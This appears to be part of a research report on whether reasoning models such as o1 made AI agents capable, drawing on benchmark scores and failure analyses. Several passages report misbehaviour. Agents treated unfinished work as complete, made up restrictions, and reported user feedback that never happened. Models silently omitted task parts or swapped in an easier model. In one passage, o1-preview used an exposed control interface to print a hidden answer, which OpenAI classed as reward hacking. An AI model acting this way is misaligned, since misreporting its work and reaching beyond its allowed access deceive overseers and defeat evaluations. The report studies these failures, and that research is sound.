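Scores on GAIA rose a long way before companies sold reasoning models, and then rose further without them. By May 2024 the best scaffold had reached 32%. In tests on 165 of the questions, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports 50.3% and 49.7% for GPT-4.1 in two different scaffolds, and a best score of 64.8% for Claude Opus 4 on a high reasoning setting. GPT-4.1 is not a reasoning model, so an agent could reach the benchmark threshold of about half on GAIA without trained reasoning. But OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, after o1, and could have trained it on text from its reasoning models.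 The result is therefore evidence that an agent doesn't need to run on a reasoning model, but it doesn't show whether reasoning models or capable agents came first.

### Slips on short tasks, unchecked work on long ones

The UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI), renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, looked at failures after GPT-4 had improved and before reasoning models were on sale. AISI (2024) published results for five unnamed public models, from tests dated to April 2024 in its *Fourth progress report* (2024). It ran the agent tests on three of the models, using a scaffold based on ReAct that let them run code, use a command line and edit files. To make sure the scaffold would not hold the models back, AISI first tried it on GAIA, where it scored 25%, second only to the scaffold that scored 32%.

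AISI sorted tasks by how long an expert software engineer would need. Short tasks, such as fixing a fault on a Linux machine, took less than an hour, while long ones, such as building a web app, could take four to 20 hours. The two best models completed between 20% and 40% of the short tasks. Neither completed any of the long tasks, although each had five attempts and an allowance of 10 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

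On short tasks, the models often failed through small errors, such as syntax errors in their code. On long tasks, they began with good plans but did not test their solutions enough or failed to correct early mistakes. They also sometimes made up restrictions or treated unfinished parts of a task as complete. That last error resembles AutoGPT's made-up user feedback a year earlier, although the later agents had a better scaffold and probably better models.

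AISI agreed with Weng that models coped badly with errors, but thought their initial plans were good, as Chen had thought of the birthday-party plan in 2023. The models of 2024 could say what to do but did not check whether they had done it. DeepSeek and OpenAI later reported that models trained to reason did check their work and go back to fix it, which makes AISI's analysis the best evidence from before o1 that missing reasoning held agents back. But the analysis is only a few sentences of description, without counts. A model could also learn to run tests by practicing on software tasks, and small slips need not reflect missing reasoning, since longer tasks offer more chances to make them.

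### GPT-4's failures and o1's

The most direct comparison comes from METR, an organisation that measures how well AI systems work on their own. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, took random samples of failed runs, 31 by the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1. They read each run and gave it exactly one label:

- Poor planning: the plan could not have worked, or the agent picked tools that could not carry it out.
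- Faulty reasoning: the agent made a mistake in mental arithmetic or logic at a crucial step.
- Premature abandonment: the agent broke off and submitted nonsense, or submitted a solution without checking it.
- Repeating failed actions: the agent kept doing the same unproductive thing, such as running a command that had already produced an error.

| Type of failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Poor planning or choice of tools | 4 (13%) | 6 (19%) |
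| Faulty arithmetic or reasoning | 6 (19%) | 7 (22%) |
| Premature abandonment | 8 (26%) | 16 (50%) |
| Repeating failed actions | 12 (39%) | 2 (6%) |
| Other | 1 (3%) | 1 (3%) |
| Total | 31 | 32 |

The fall in repeated actions is large even for samples this small. Under Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples, chance alone would produce a difference at least that big about 0.2% of the time. For the rise in premature abandonment, that probability is about 7%, which is weak evidence of a real change. The differences in planning and reasoning are two runs and one run, and could easily be noise.

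The share of failures caused by faulty reasoning did not fall from GPT-4 to o1, even though o1 was trained to reason. But o1 failed less often overall, and Kwa and colleagues note that its failures came on more challenging tasks, where a model that reasons better can still reason wrongly. The shares also add up to 100%, so when one kind of failure becomes rare, the others make up more of the total. Without the repeated actions, the two models' failures look much more alike. Of GPT-4's other 19 failures, 42% were premature abandonment, 32% faulty reasoning and 21% poor planning. For o1's other 30, the figures are 53%, 23% and 20%.

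The clearest difference is that o1 got stuck much less. This could well be a benefit of reasoning, because a model that thinks about an error message before its next command has a chance to see that the same command will fail again. Giving each run only one label may hide some of the benefit. If GPT-4 misunderstood an error and then repeated itself 20 times, the run would probably be labeled as repetition and the misunderstanding would not be counted.

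One problem with giving trained reasoning the credit is that GPT-4 and o1 ran in different scaffolds. GPT-4 used a basic one called modular, in which the model writes one command and the scaffold executes it. METR moved o1 to another, called triframe, because o1 seemed to struggle with using tools, responding to feedback and "generally acting as an agent". In triframe, the model writes a plan, then three possible commands that follow the plan and three that ignore it. It scores all six commands twice, on a scale from −2 to 2, and the scaffold executes the one with the highest average. This procedure alone could break a loop, since the model has to come up with alternatives and compare them before every action. METR's engineers also put two to three weeks of work into adapting the set-up to o1, far more than they spent on most other models.

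METR's reason for changing the scaffold is evidence that reasoning ability alone was not enough to make a capable agent. In late 2024, o1 was among the best models at reasoning through exam problems, but it was still awkward as an agent until engineers changed the scaffold around it.

The second problem is that more than a year passed between the two models, and other models got better at recovering from mistakes in that time. Kwa and colleagues write that this improvement began with GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024 without any reasoning training. In their examples from a task about fixing a small program, a version of GPT-4 from April 2024 put a backslash in the wrong place, tried many times to repair the resulting error, and gave up. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also a non-reasoning model, put new code in the wrong place and failed several times to edit the file with a command-line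 tool. It then rewrote the whole file, which worked.

In other examples the reasoning models do better than GPT-4o. One task asked for the tallest building in the world in 1972. GPT-4o looked only at buildings completed that year, but the early version of o1 correctly included older ones. The early o1 also edited files efficiently, where GPT-4o sometimes wrote a script one line at a time, with a separate command for each line. GPT-4o's mistake about the buildings is plainly an error of reasoning, while its inefficient editing looks more like a lack of practice with the tools.

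The abandoned runs are harder to reconcile with the idea that a lack of reasoning held agents back. They made up half of o1's failures, and they include cases of submitting work without checking it, a problem AISI also reported in models without reasoning training. OpenAI had promoted o1 partly for its ability to catch its own mistakes, but being able to check algebra evidently did not guarantee that it would run its program before submitting it. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the increase in such failures may be due to the harder tasks or to a quirk of o1.

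AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, a later study of cybersecurity runs, found that other agents gave up easily. Several agents wrote in about 30% of their messages that they could not solve the task with the information they had. AISI had also told the agents to call a tool in every turn, but two of them did so less than half the time.

Some weaknesses persisted in every model METR tested. The agents had trouble telling whether a solution was right when there was no test to run. They also tended to guess before looking things up. In one task, a file explained how to use a piece of software, but the agents typically made up commands and opened the file only after an error. METR also tried GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 on a few real issues from its own code. The issue METR's staff found easiest, adding simple comments to ten files, took them less than five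 minutes. The three models did not manage it in about 30 attempts. Kwa and colleagues thought the models knew the necessary techniques but struggled with the amount of context in a real project.

### Which explanation fits which failure

Most of these failures fit more than one explanation, so the table gives the best-supported one first and the main rival beside it.

| Recorded failure | Best-supported explanation | Main rival |
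|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT did not ask for missing details | Scaffold, since the prompt forbade it | Training |
| AutoGPT reported feedback and uploads that never happened | Training, since GPT-4 had little practice at acting | Reasoning |
| BabyAGI kept replacing its task list | Memory | Scaffold |
| Replies in the wrong format | Training | Scaffold |
| Long runs at the user's expense | Cost and speed | Reasoning, where a loop ran up the bill |
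| AutoGPT scored far below GPT-4 with plugins on GAIA | Scaffold | None strong |
| GPT-4 scored zero at GAIA's level 3, even with plugins | Step reliability | Reasoning |
| Small slips on AISI's short tasks | Step reliability | Training |
| Untested work and uncorrected mistakes on AISI's long tasks | Reasoning | Training |
| GPT-4 repeated failed actions in METR's tests | Reasoning | Training in recovery |
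| Bad plans and wrong inferences in METR's tests | Reasoning | Step reliability |
| o1 gave up or submitted unchecked work | Training | Harder tasks |
| Models failed at simple edits across METR's code | Memory | Training |

AutoGPT's failures are mostly poor evidence that agents had to wait for reasoning models. Its scaffold kept GPT-4 from using much of the ability it already had, and fixing that did not require a reasoning model. The runs of 2024 are better evidence, because scaffolds had improved by then and the remaining failures often happened because a model did not notice or repair its mistakes. However, training on long runs of real actions could also teach a model to do this, and METR's counts cannot separate that effect from the effect of reasoning. A third sample, of failed runs by GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the scaffold that o1 used, would have helped. If those models had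 also stopped repeating themselves, trained reasoning would be an unlikely cause of the improvement.

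## How small errors add up over many steps

An agent can choose well at almost every step and still fail most long tasks. Suppose that each step succeeds with probability *p*, that the steps do not affect one another, and that a single failed step ruins the task. The chance of completing two steps is then *p* × *p*, and the chance of completing *n* steps is *p*ⁿ. To find the length of task that the agent completes half the time, set *p*ⁿ equal to 0.5 and solve for *n*:

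*n* = ln 0.5 / ln *p*

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the answer is the agent's even-odds length.

| Chance that a step succeeds | Even-odds length | Chance of completing 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 14 steps | 8% |
| 99% | 69 steps | 61% |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 95% |

The small AutoGPT task that Xiao priced at $14.40 had 50 steps. An agent that got 95% of steps right would complete about one such task in 13, so AutoGPT could have failed at most of its jobs even if GPT-4 rarely made mistakes.

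The same arithmetic can make progress look abrupt. A model that improves from 98% to 99% accuracy per step gains only one percentage point on a test of single steps. But its success rate on 50-step tasks rises from 36% to 61%, passing the benchmark threshold of about half. As long as errors are rare, halving the error rate roughly doubles the number of steps in a task the model can complete half the time.

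Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used this argument against language models in March 2023, the month AutoGPT came out. If each token has a chance *e* of being wrong, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens is right is (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as the answer gets longer. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) objects that this holds only if the errors are independent. Each new token depends on the model's earlier output, and some evidence suggests that the error rate falls at certain points in a text.

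On simple tasks the formula does fairly well. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compared several curves with the results of 10,664 runs, and a curve of the form *p*ⁿ fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, success fell suddenly, with strong models staying almost perfect up to some critical length. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) propose a theory that might explain these sudden drops. In their theory, small errors build up in a model's attention mechanism, the part that determines which earlier text it draws on, and the output goes wrong only when the total crosses a threshold. Their predictions closely matched the accuracy of three models, including DeepSeek-R1, on arithmetic and other repetitive tasks.

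### Recovering from errors

The formula also assumes that an agent never repairs a mistake. If 5% of steps go wrong but the agent notices and repairs nine in ten of those errors, only 0.5% of steps ruin the task. The task length at which the agent has an even chance of success then rises from 14 steps to 138.

| Share of errors repaired | Steps that ruin the task | Even-odds length | Chance of completing 50 steps |
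|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 14 steps | 8% |
| Half | 2.5% | 27 steps | 28% |
| Nine in ten | 0.5% | 138 steps | 78% |
| 99 in 100 | 0.05% | 1,386 steps | 98% |

In this example the agent never gets any better at doing a step right the first time. Someone who gave it 50-step tasks before and after it learned to repair nine errors in ten would see it go from failing almost always to succeeding more often than not, and could easily conclude that it had only now become an agent. (The table ignores the extra steps that repairs take, which would shorten these lengths somewhat.)

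The most obvious way trained reasoning could have helped is by making agents better at recovering from mistakes. Both o1 and DeepSeek-R1 learned to check their work, and in METR's sample o1 repeated failed actions much less than GPT-4 did. But an agent can recover only if the mistake can be undone, as when it has broken a file rather than sent an email.

Measured recovery rates are well below nine in ten. *When to Intervene?* (2026) found that agents that had already recovered from one error in a run recovered from 56.8% of later ones. The rate was 76.0% for later errors of the same type and 47.5% for those of a different type. If these rates applied to every error in a run, the run length at which an agent has even odds of success would be about two to four times what it would be with no recovery. Repairing an error did not guarantee that the agent finished, because other errors could still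 prevent it.

Some models repeat their errors instead of recovering from them. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that agents built on small models became more likely to make a tool call after the same call had failed, and more likely still after it had failed twice. Rewriting the error message made almost no difference, because the models tended to copy the text of the failed call, which was still in the prompt.

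### Ord's half-life

Toby Ord (2025) applied the compounding argument to real agents in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* He used data from Kwa and colleagues at METR, who timed skilled people on 170 tasks, mostly in software, and then gave the tasks to agents. An agent's time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the agent completes 50% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon was 59 minutes.

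Ord's model assumes only that an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute of work. A minute of work here means the amount a person would get done in a minute. Statisticians call this chance of failing a hazard rate. When it is constant, the agent's chance of success falls with task length along the same curve as radioactive decay, so the time horizon is a half-life. If *h* is the half-life, the agent completes a task of length *t* with probability 0.5^(*t*/*h*).

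This explains why an agent that can do a day's work may still fail at two days' work. On Ord's model, an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has only a 25% chance of completing two. The model also predicts how much the time horizon shrinks when a higher success rate is required. The length of task an agent completes 80% of the time should be about a third of its half-life, the length it completes 50% of the time. For 99%, it should be about one seventieth, which for Claude 3.7 Sonnet would be under a minute.

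Ord thought the fit, if it held up, was indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. The people METR had timed seemed to do better. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half and more than 20% of twelve-hour tasks, compared with the roughly 6% expected if their failure rate had been constant. This may be because people repair their mistakes, though Ord noted that mixing people of different ability would produce the same pattern.

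### Human time and falling failure rates

METR's description of its tasks is a problem for the half-life model. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, human time measures how difficult a task is, and agents usually take fewer actions than people because they often write a program in one go. A two-hour task therefore need not take an agent twice as many steps as a one-hour task. METR also leaves out long tasks that split easily into independent pieces. It would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. The formula *p*ⁿ fits those problems much better than it fits the typical long task, which is more like debugging a complex system where each fix reveals a new problem.

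The time a task takes a human also leaves out much of what makes it hard for an agent. METR (2026) reports that time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software work, partly because models perceive the screen poorly.

The other problem is that the failure rate does not look constant. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, where a constant rate predicts about three times. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate after another researcher reanalysed METR's data with a more flexible curve:

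success rate = exp(−(*t*/*λ*)^*k*)

Here *λ* sets the overall scale. The failure rate stays constant during a task when *k* is 1, falls when *k* is below 1, and rises when *k* is above 1. Estimates of *k* for AI agents clustered around 0.6, and the estimate for people was about 0.37. With *k* at 0.6, an agent would complete about 20% of tasks four times as long as its 50% horizon, compared with 6% at a constant failure rate. It would do worse than a constant rate predicts on very short tasks.

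A mix of easy and hard tasks can make the measured failure rate fall with task length, even if agents don't become safer as they settle into a task. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to the original paper. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour's worth of an easy task and a 10% chance for a hard one, and half of all tasks are easy. It completes 50% of one-hour tasks and 41% of two-hour tasks (the average of 81% and 1%), well above the 25% that a single constant rate would give. The failure rate is constant within every task, but the overall success curve flattens because almost all the long tasks that the agent completes are easy.

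GPT-5's chance of success varied among METR's tasks, even those of similar length. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. METR usually runs each task six times, so if GPT-5 had had an even chance on every task, it would have succeeded in all six runs on only about one task in 64.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that if an agent's success rate falls slowly enough as tasks get longer, as it does in most of METR's curves, the curve is compatible with a constant, falling or rising failure rate within tasks. Repeated runs of the same tasks gave no evidence that the failure rate falls. For each of the five strongest models in METR's older data, the runs pointed to a rising rate, assuming that the first part of a long task is no harder than a short task made of the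 same steps.

Zhao then tested that condition on chains of simple arithmetic, in which each result fed into the next, and found that it can fail. The reasoning model Qwen3-8B got every step of a 24-step chain right in 697 of 800 runs. When the same 24 steps were the first half of a 48-step chain, it got them all right in only 573. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, although they added just 144 tokens. A second reasoning model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger drop on longer chains. So even for models with trained reasoning, a step's chance of success can depend on how long the whole task is, and the simple formula does not allow for that.

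An agent still needs very reliable steps to do long tasks, but precise forecasts at high reliability are unsafe. Ord's newer curve and the one METR uses fit the data about equally well, yet the newer curve gives a 99% horizon only one twentieth as long. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, far more than it has. This makes the work threshold hard to judge, because it requires a success rate much closer to 99% than to 50%.

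### Carrying out a plan

Real tasks mix planning with execution, so it is often unclear which one caused a failure. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, designed a task that requires no planning. The model gets a dictionary in which each five-letter word stands for a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn it receives one or more words, looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total. The words serve as the plan, and the dictionary contains all the knowledge the model needs.

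Sinha and colleagues first gave one word per turn to seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, which had to answer immediately without writing any reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first step right every time, but within 15 turns even the best, Qwen3-32B, was less than 50% likely to have made no mistakes. The formula gives about the same result for a model that gets 95% of steps right. The models could look up a word or add two numbers almost perfectly when that was the whole task, but they had trouble doing both while keeping track of the total.

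Their accuracy also got worse as the task went on. To test whether the length of the conversation alone explained this, Sinha and colleagues wrote fake histories with a chosen share of wrong answers. They then measured accuracy at turn 100, counting only the latest addition and not mistakes in the total it started from. Accuracy was lower than at the start even when the history had no errors, so length did matter, but it fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. Sinha and colleagues call this second effect self-conditioning. A model that has learned to continue text in the most likely way may continue a record full of mistakes by making more of them. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 handled a long, correct history well, but past errors still lowered their accuracy.

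With thinking mode on, Qwen3 models were no longer thrown off by their earlier mistakes: their accuracy at turn 100 was about the same whether their previous answers were all wrong or all correct. Prompting Gemma3 models to reason step by step did not have this result, which suggests that trained reasoning works better here than the prompted kind AutoGPT used.

It is less clear why the Qwen3 models did better. Reinforcement learning may have taught them to aim for a correct answer instead of a likely continuation. But the set-up also deleted their thoughts from earlier turns, while the Gemma3 models had to keep theirs or they stopped reasoning. The Qwen3 models may have done better partly because they began each turn without their earlier thoughts. Sinha and colleagues support this explanation with their finding that models without thinking also did much better when they could see only the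 last few turns. A scaffold can limit the history this way without any change to the model.

A second test measured how many words a model could add up in a single turn and still be right at least 80% of the time. The last column applies the compounding formula to each result, as if every step had the same chance of error.

| Model | Thinking | Steps in one turn | Implied errors |
|---|---|---|---|
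| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 6 at most | 1 in 27 steps or worse |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 120 | 1 in 540 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | About 200 | 1 in 900 |
| Grok 4 | Yes | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Yes | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |

The jump from six steps with V3 to 200 with R1 exaggerates what trained reasoning adds. DeepSeek built both from the same base model, but V3 had to add the whole list without writing anything down. Models without trained reasoning also managed many more steps once they could write out their working, which agents had been allowed to do since AutoGPT. Trained reasoning improved on written working, but the gap between V3 and R1 includes the gains from both.

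An agent with a calculator would not need to add these numbers itself, and Sinha and colleagues say that doing well on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks. They also read records of failed runs on more realistic benchmarks and estimated that about 20% of failures on GAIA and 48% on ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning. These figures are rough, since deciding whether an agent's step was wrong often takes judgement.

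In real tasks, an agent's mistakes change the world as well as its history. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) points out that the evidence for self-conditioning came from invented histories that weren't connected to any environment. If an agent has deleted the wrong file, removing that step from its history may stop it from repeating the mistake, but the file is still missing and the agent no longer knows why.

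### Which improvement gets the credit

Better reasoning is one way to make steps reliable, and voting is another. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes MAKER, a system that solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The solution takes 1,048,575 moves, so a system needs an error rate of about one in 1.5 million per move to have even odds of completing it. MAKER divided the work among a huge number of agents and had the model vote on each move. Suppose a model is wrong 1% of the time and its errors are independent. If the scaffold accepts the first move to collect three votes, the error rate falls to about one in 100,000, and requiring more votes lowers it further.

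Voting does not always work this well. Sinha and colleagues tried it on their running-total task and gained very little, perhaps because every vote came from a model that had read the same history. Few jobs divide as neatly as Towers of Hanoi, but MAKER shows that a scaffold can make a system extremely reliable when the task suits it.

The compounding formula explains how a modest improvement in any part of an agent could have made it usable, but not which part improved. It also shows how a later improvement can seem more important than an earlier one that removed just as many errors. Imagine an agent that goes wrong on 5% of steps, with 2% due to badly formatted commands, 2% to bad reasoning, and 1% to other causes. If function calling removes the formatting errors first, the length of task the agent has even odds of completing rises from 14 steps to 23. If a reasoning model then removes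 the reasoning errors, that length rises to 69. The second gain is about five times as large as the first, although each change removed the same number of errors. If the reasoning model had come first, function calling would have produced the larger gain.

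## Putting a reasoning model into an existing agent

One way to test whether trained reasoning helps an agent is to replace its non-reasoning model with a reasoning model and repeat the same tasks. Several organisations did this with OpenAI's o1 models in the second half of 2024. The o1 models usually beat GPT-4o, OpenAI's main non-reasoning model at the time. But they were often no better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and in one popular scaffold o1 did much worse than GPT-4o. The results depended a lot on how well the model could use the scaffold's tools.

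### Devin with o1-preview

The most favourable result came out on 12 September 2024, the day OpenAI released o1-preview. Cognition had spent several weeks testing the o1 models in Devin-Base, a simplified version of its programming agent. The customer version of Devin ran on models Cognition had trained further on its own data, which would have obscured the effect of a new model. In Devin-Base, engineers could switch the parts that ran on GPT-4o to o1-preview or o1-mini, a smaller and faster reasoning model.

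The test tasks came from cognition-golden, an internal benchmark modelled on what customers ask for. In one task, the user gives Devin the address of a data feed and asks for a dashboard that charts it. Devin gets a real Linux machine and has to install the software itself. A simulated user answers its questions and, when Devin says it has finished, asks it to set a particular password. A second agent then logs in to the dashboard, looks at the charts and checks that the software behind them is reading the feed. This task is much closer to a real job than fixing an issue in SWE-bench.

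Cognition reported significant improvements from switching Devin to o1 models, and described one task that showed the difference clearly. Devin had to judge the sentiment of a social media post using two software libraries, and the task's designers had made sure that the program would crash with an error about a package called emoji. The right fix is to install an older version of the package, but the error can look like a fault in how the program handles emoji, and the page that explains the fix belongs to a different library. Devin often went wrong at this point with GPT-4o, whereas with o1-preview it consistently looked the problem up online and found the fix. One would expect this kind of improvement if poor reasoning about unexpected errors had been holding agents back.

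Cognition had an interest in the result, however. OpenAI had given it early access to the models, and it described itself as a partner in their release. Cognition chose the example, and nobody outside the company can run the benchmark. The engineers also could not simply swap in the new models. They found that asking o1 to think out loud, a standard technique with earlier models, often worked worse than asking only for the final answer, and that repeated instructions, common in prompts for earlier models, made o1 perform worse. o1-preview also followed detailed instructions less predictably than GPT-4o, and the o1 models were several times slower.

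The version of Devin that customers used scored highest in the same test, at 74.2%, although Cognition had not yet fully integrated o1 into it. Cognition had trained its models on tasks like those in the benchmark, but not on the test tasks themselves. Further training on agent tasks therefore seems to have improved Devin more than o1-preview did, although the customers' version may also have differed from Devin-Base in other ways.

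### Good plans, poor use of tools

OpenAI's own tests gave less favorable results. In the *OpenAI o1 System Card*, a safety report published the same day, OpenAI (2024) wrote that o1-preview and o1-mini were "not trained to use code execution or file editing tools", so it ran SWE-bench Verified with a scaffold called Agentless. Agentless follows a fixed sequence in which it prompts the model to locate the fault, prompts it to write repairs, and then uses tests to choose between them. The model never decides what to do next, so Agentless isn't an agent in the sense used in this report. Its scores mainly measure how well a model reasons about code.

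| Model in Agentless | Issues fixed |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 33.2% |
| o1-mini before safety training | 31.6% |
| o1-mini after safety training | 35.8% |
| o1-preview before safety training | 38.4% |
| o1-preview after safety training, near-final version | 28.4% |
| o1-preview, final version | 41.4% |

The final o1-preview beat GPT-4o by eight points. It also beat its own near-final version by 13 points, although both presumably had the same training in reasoning. Late changes in post-training can therefore affect a score more than the difference between GPT-4o and a reasoning model. GPT-4o's score covers all 500 issues and the near-final models' scores cover 477, but this is unlikely to explain gaps of this size. The full o1 did not improve on o1-preview, scoring 40.9% against 41.3% in a later OpenAI system card.

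OpenAI also gave the models three larger tasks that required them to act on their own: building a web server that gave people access to a language model after checking them through the Bitcoin network, getting the open model Mistral 7B running on a server, and signing up with a cloud provider and starting a machine with a powerful graphics chip. GPT-4o, o1-mini and o1-preview failed all three, although they did well on many of the smaller steps. An automatic grader sometimes passed a run, but when OpenAI's staff read those runs, they found that the model had left out major parts without reporting it. In several, it had used an easier model in place of Mistral 7B.

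In a small test of laboratory-related tasks, OpenAI judged an older model, GPT-4 Turbo, the most capable and o1-preview second. GPT-4 Turbo ordered DNA through a web browser in all ten of its attempts, while o1-preview and GPT-4o each succeeded once with the same browsing software. o1-mini succeeded every time, so reasoning models were not consistently better or worse than the others.

o1-preview showed signs of being a capable agent when it had tools it could handle. In one cybersecurity exercise, the machine it was supposed to break into had failed to start. The model scanned the network for it and found a control interface that OpenAI had left open by mistake. It briefly tried to diagnose the failure, then launched a new copy of the machine with an instruction to print the hidden answer. OpenAI classed this as reward hacking, which means reaching a goal by a route the designers did not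 intend. It was impressive as agentic work, because the model met several surprises in a row and changed its approach each time, which AutoGPT seldom managed. But OpenAI noted that in other runs the o1 models stuck with a strategy that had failed, or had a good idea and carried it out badly.

METR tested the models independently and found that they "did not exceed the capabilities of the best existing public model", which was the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It had less than a week with o1-preview and about two weeks with an earlier version. According to OpenAI's system card, o1-preview scored below the public models in METR's basic scaffold because it struggled to use tools and respond to their output. But it seemed better than those models at writing code in one go, planning and suggesting corrections.

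METR's engineers then adapted the scaffold to these strengths. They had the o1 models advise other models, and had the agent choose among several options at each step. With these changes, o1-preview performed about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the basic scaffold. The changes had smaller and mixed effects on other models, so they mostly made up for a weakness of o1-preview rather than improving agents in general. Triframe, the scaffold METR later used to study o1's failures, is also built around comparing several possible actions before taking one.

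o1-preview still failed many tasks in the adapted scaffold, but METR thought only a small proportion of the failures reflected fundamental limits of the model. It expected a little more training, or more computing power per task, to fix many of the others, and declined to put an upper limit on what the models could do. If METR was right, o1-preview already reasoned well enough for much of this work and mainly lacked practice with tools. METR made this judgement in a hurry, before anyone had fixed the failures, but it fits what OpenAI disclosed about the model's training.

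### One simple agent for every model

In December 2024, the American and British governments' AI safety institutes published tests of the full o1 in *Joint Pre-Deployment Test* (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Unlike METR, they put every model into the same kind of simple loop, based on ReAct. But the early version of o1 they received had trouble calling tools and formatting its output, so they adjusted the prompts and added simple ways to recover from errors.

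The scores below are averages for a single attempt. For MLAgentBench, in which the agent has to improve a machine-learning program, 0% is the quality of the starting program and 100% is the best human result. The last six rows are the British institute's tests, for which it did not report GPT-4o's scores.

| Test | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October) | o1-preview | o1 |
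|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench: 40 security challenges | 21% | 26% | 30% | 26% | 35% |
| MLAgentBench: nine tasks | 24% | 30% | 49% | 49% | 48% |
| GAIA, level 1 | – | 33% | 40% | 44% | 50% |
| GAIA, level 2 | – | 21% | 29% | 33% | 44% |
| GAIA, level 3 | – | 4% | 12% | 21% | 26% |
| Working with faulty tools | – | 60% | 72% | 73% | 24% |
| All tasks under an hour | – | 46% | 58% | 60% | 55% |
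| All tasks of an hour or more | – | 18% | 22% | 7% | 12% |

In nearly the same agent, the reasoning model o1 solved more of the security challenges than GPT-4o and scored twice as high on the machine-learning tasks. On GAIA, o1 did better than both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at every level. Its relative lead was largest on the hardest questions, where GPT-4 with plugins had scored zero in 2023.

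The security challenges also partly show how o1 improved on the other models. Within ten attempts, it solved every challenge that any of them solved, plus three that none did. All three were in cryptography, probably the category most like the mathematics that o1 was good at. US AISI and UK AISI also found that o1 kept solving challenges late in its runs, after the other models had mostly stopped making progress. By using extra steps productively, it overcame one of the main problems agents had in 2023, when extra steps mostly cost money without producing progress.

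o1 compares much less favourably with the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had no reasoning training but matched o1 on the machine-learning tasks and beat it on software engineering, by 67% to 50%. Claude also did better on the long tasks, though there were only three groups of these and the margins of error were wide. One would expect a model that works through problems at length to have its biggest advantage on long tasks, but neither o1 nor o1-preview had an advantage there.

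The strangest result came from the test with faulty tools, in which the model has to notice when a tool returns a wrong result and still give a correct answer. This should suit a model trained to check its work, and o1-preview did well at 73%. But o1 scored 24%, far below every other model in the table. Both had been trained to reason, so a lack of reasoning can't explain the low score. The early version's trouble with calling tools is a more likely cause. If so, a fault of that kind can hide much of a model's ability.

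Other comparisons from this period are just as uneven. The researcher Benedikt Stroebl collected them on a website, *Reasoning Model Evaluations*, and many of the gains listed there are on tests where the model only has to produce an answer. For example, accuracy on problems from a programming olympiad rose from 11.2% with GPT-4 to 33.9% with o1. On puzzles about planning how to stack blocks, o1-preview scored 97.8%, well above earlier models, but its score fell to 52.8% when the testers disguised the wording.

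The site records no significant improvement on three tests of agents: Cybench, CORE-Bench and GAIA. On Cybench, o1-preview also did no better than Claude in the institutes' tests. On CORE-Bench, where agents have to reproduce the results of published research, o1-mini scored 24.4% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37.8%. On GAIA with a standard scaffold, o1-mini scored 37%, GPT-4o 35% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 58%. The CORE-Bench and GAIA results are weaker evidence against reasoning than they appear, because they compare a small model, o1-mini, with large ones.

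Stroebl warns that researchers tend to test reasoning models where they expect an improvement, and may not report the tests that show none. The list of gains is therefore probably longer than it should be. Some of the gains were in agents, including Cognition's, but the list suggests that a higher score on exam-like problems was a poor guide to how much an agent would improve.

### The same swap in three scaffolds

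If o1's trouble was with tools, switching from GPT-4o to o1 should have different effects in different scaffolds. *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025) reports results for both models in three scaffolds on the 500 Python issues of SWE-bench Verified. Agentless sets the order of the work, while SWE-agent and OpenHands let the model choose its own actions.

| Scaffold | GPT-4o | o1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October) |
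|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless | 36.2% | 48.2% | 42.4% |
| SWE-agent | 18.8% | 28.8% | 24.8% |
| OpenHands | 25.6% | 16.0% | 39.0% |

Someone who had tried only SWE-agent would have concluded that a reasoning model made a better agent, and someone who had tried only OpenHands would have concluded the opposite. The result in SWE-agent matters because it shows that o1 could benefit an agent that made its own decisions, and was not just good at answering the questions in Agentless. (DeepSeek-R1 had no such success, and fixed only 2% of the issues in SWE-agent.)

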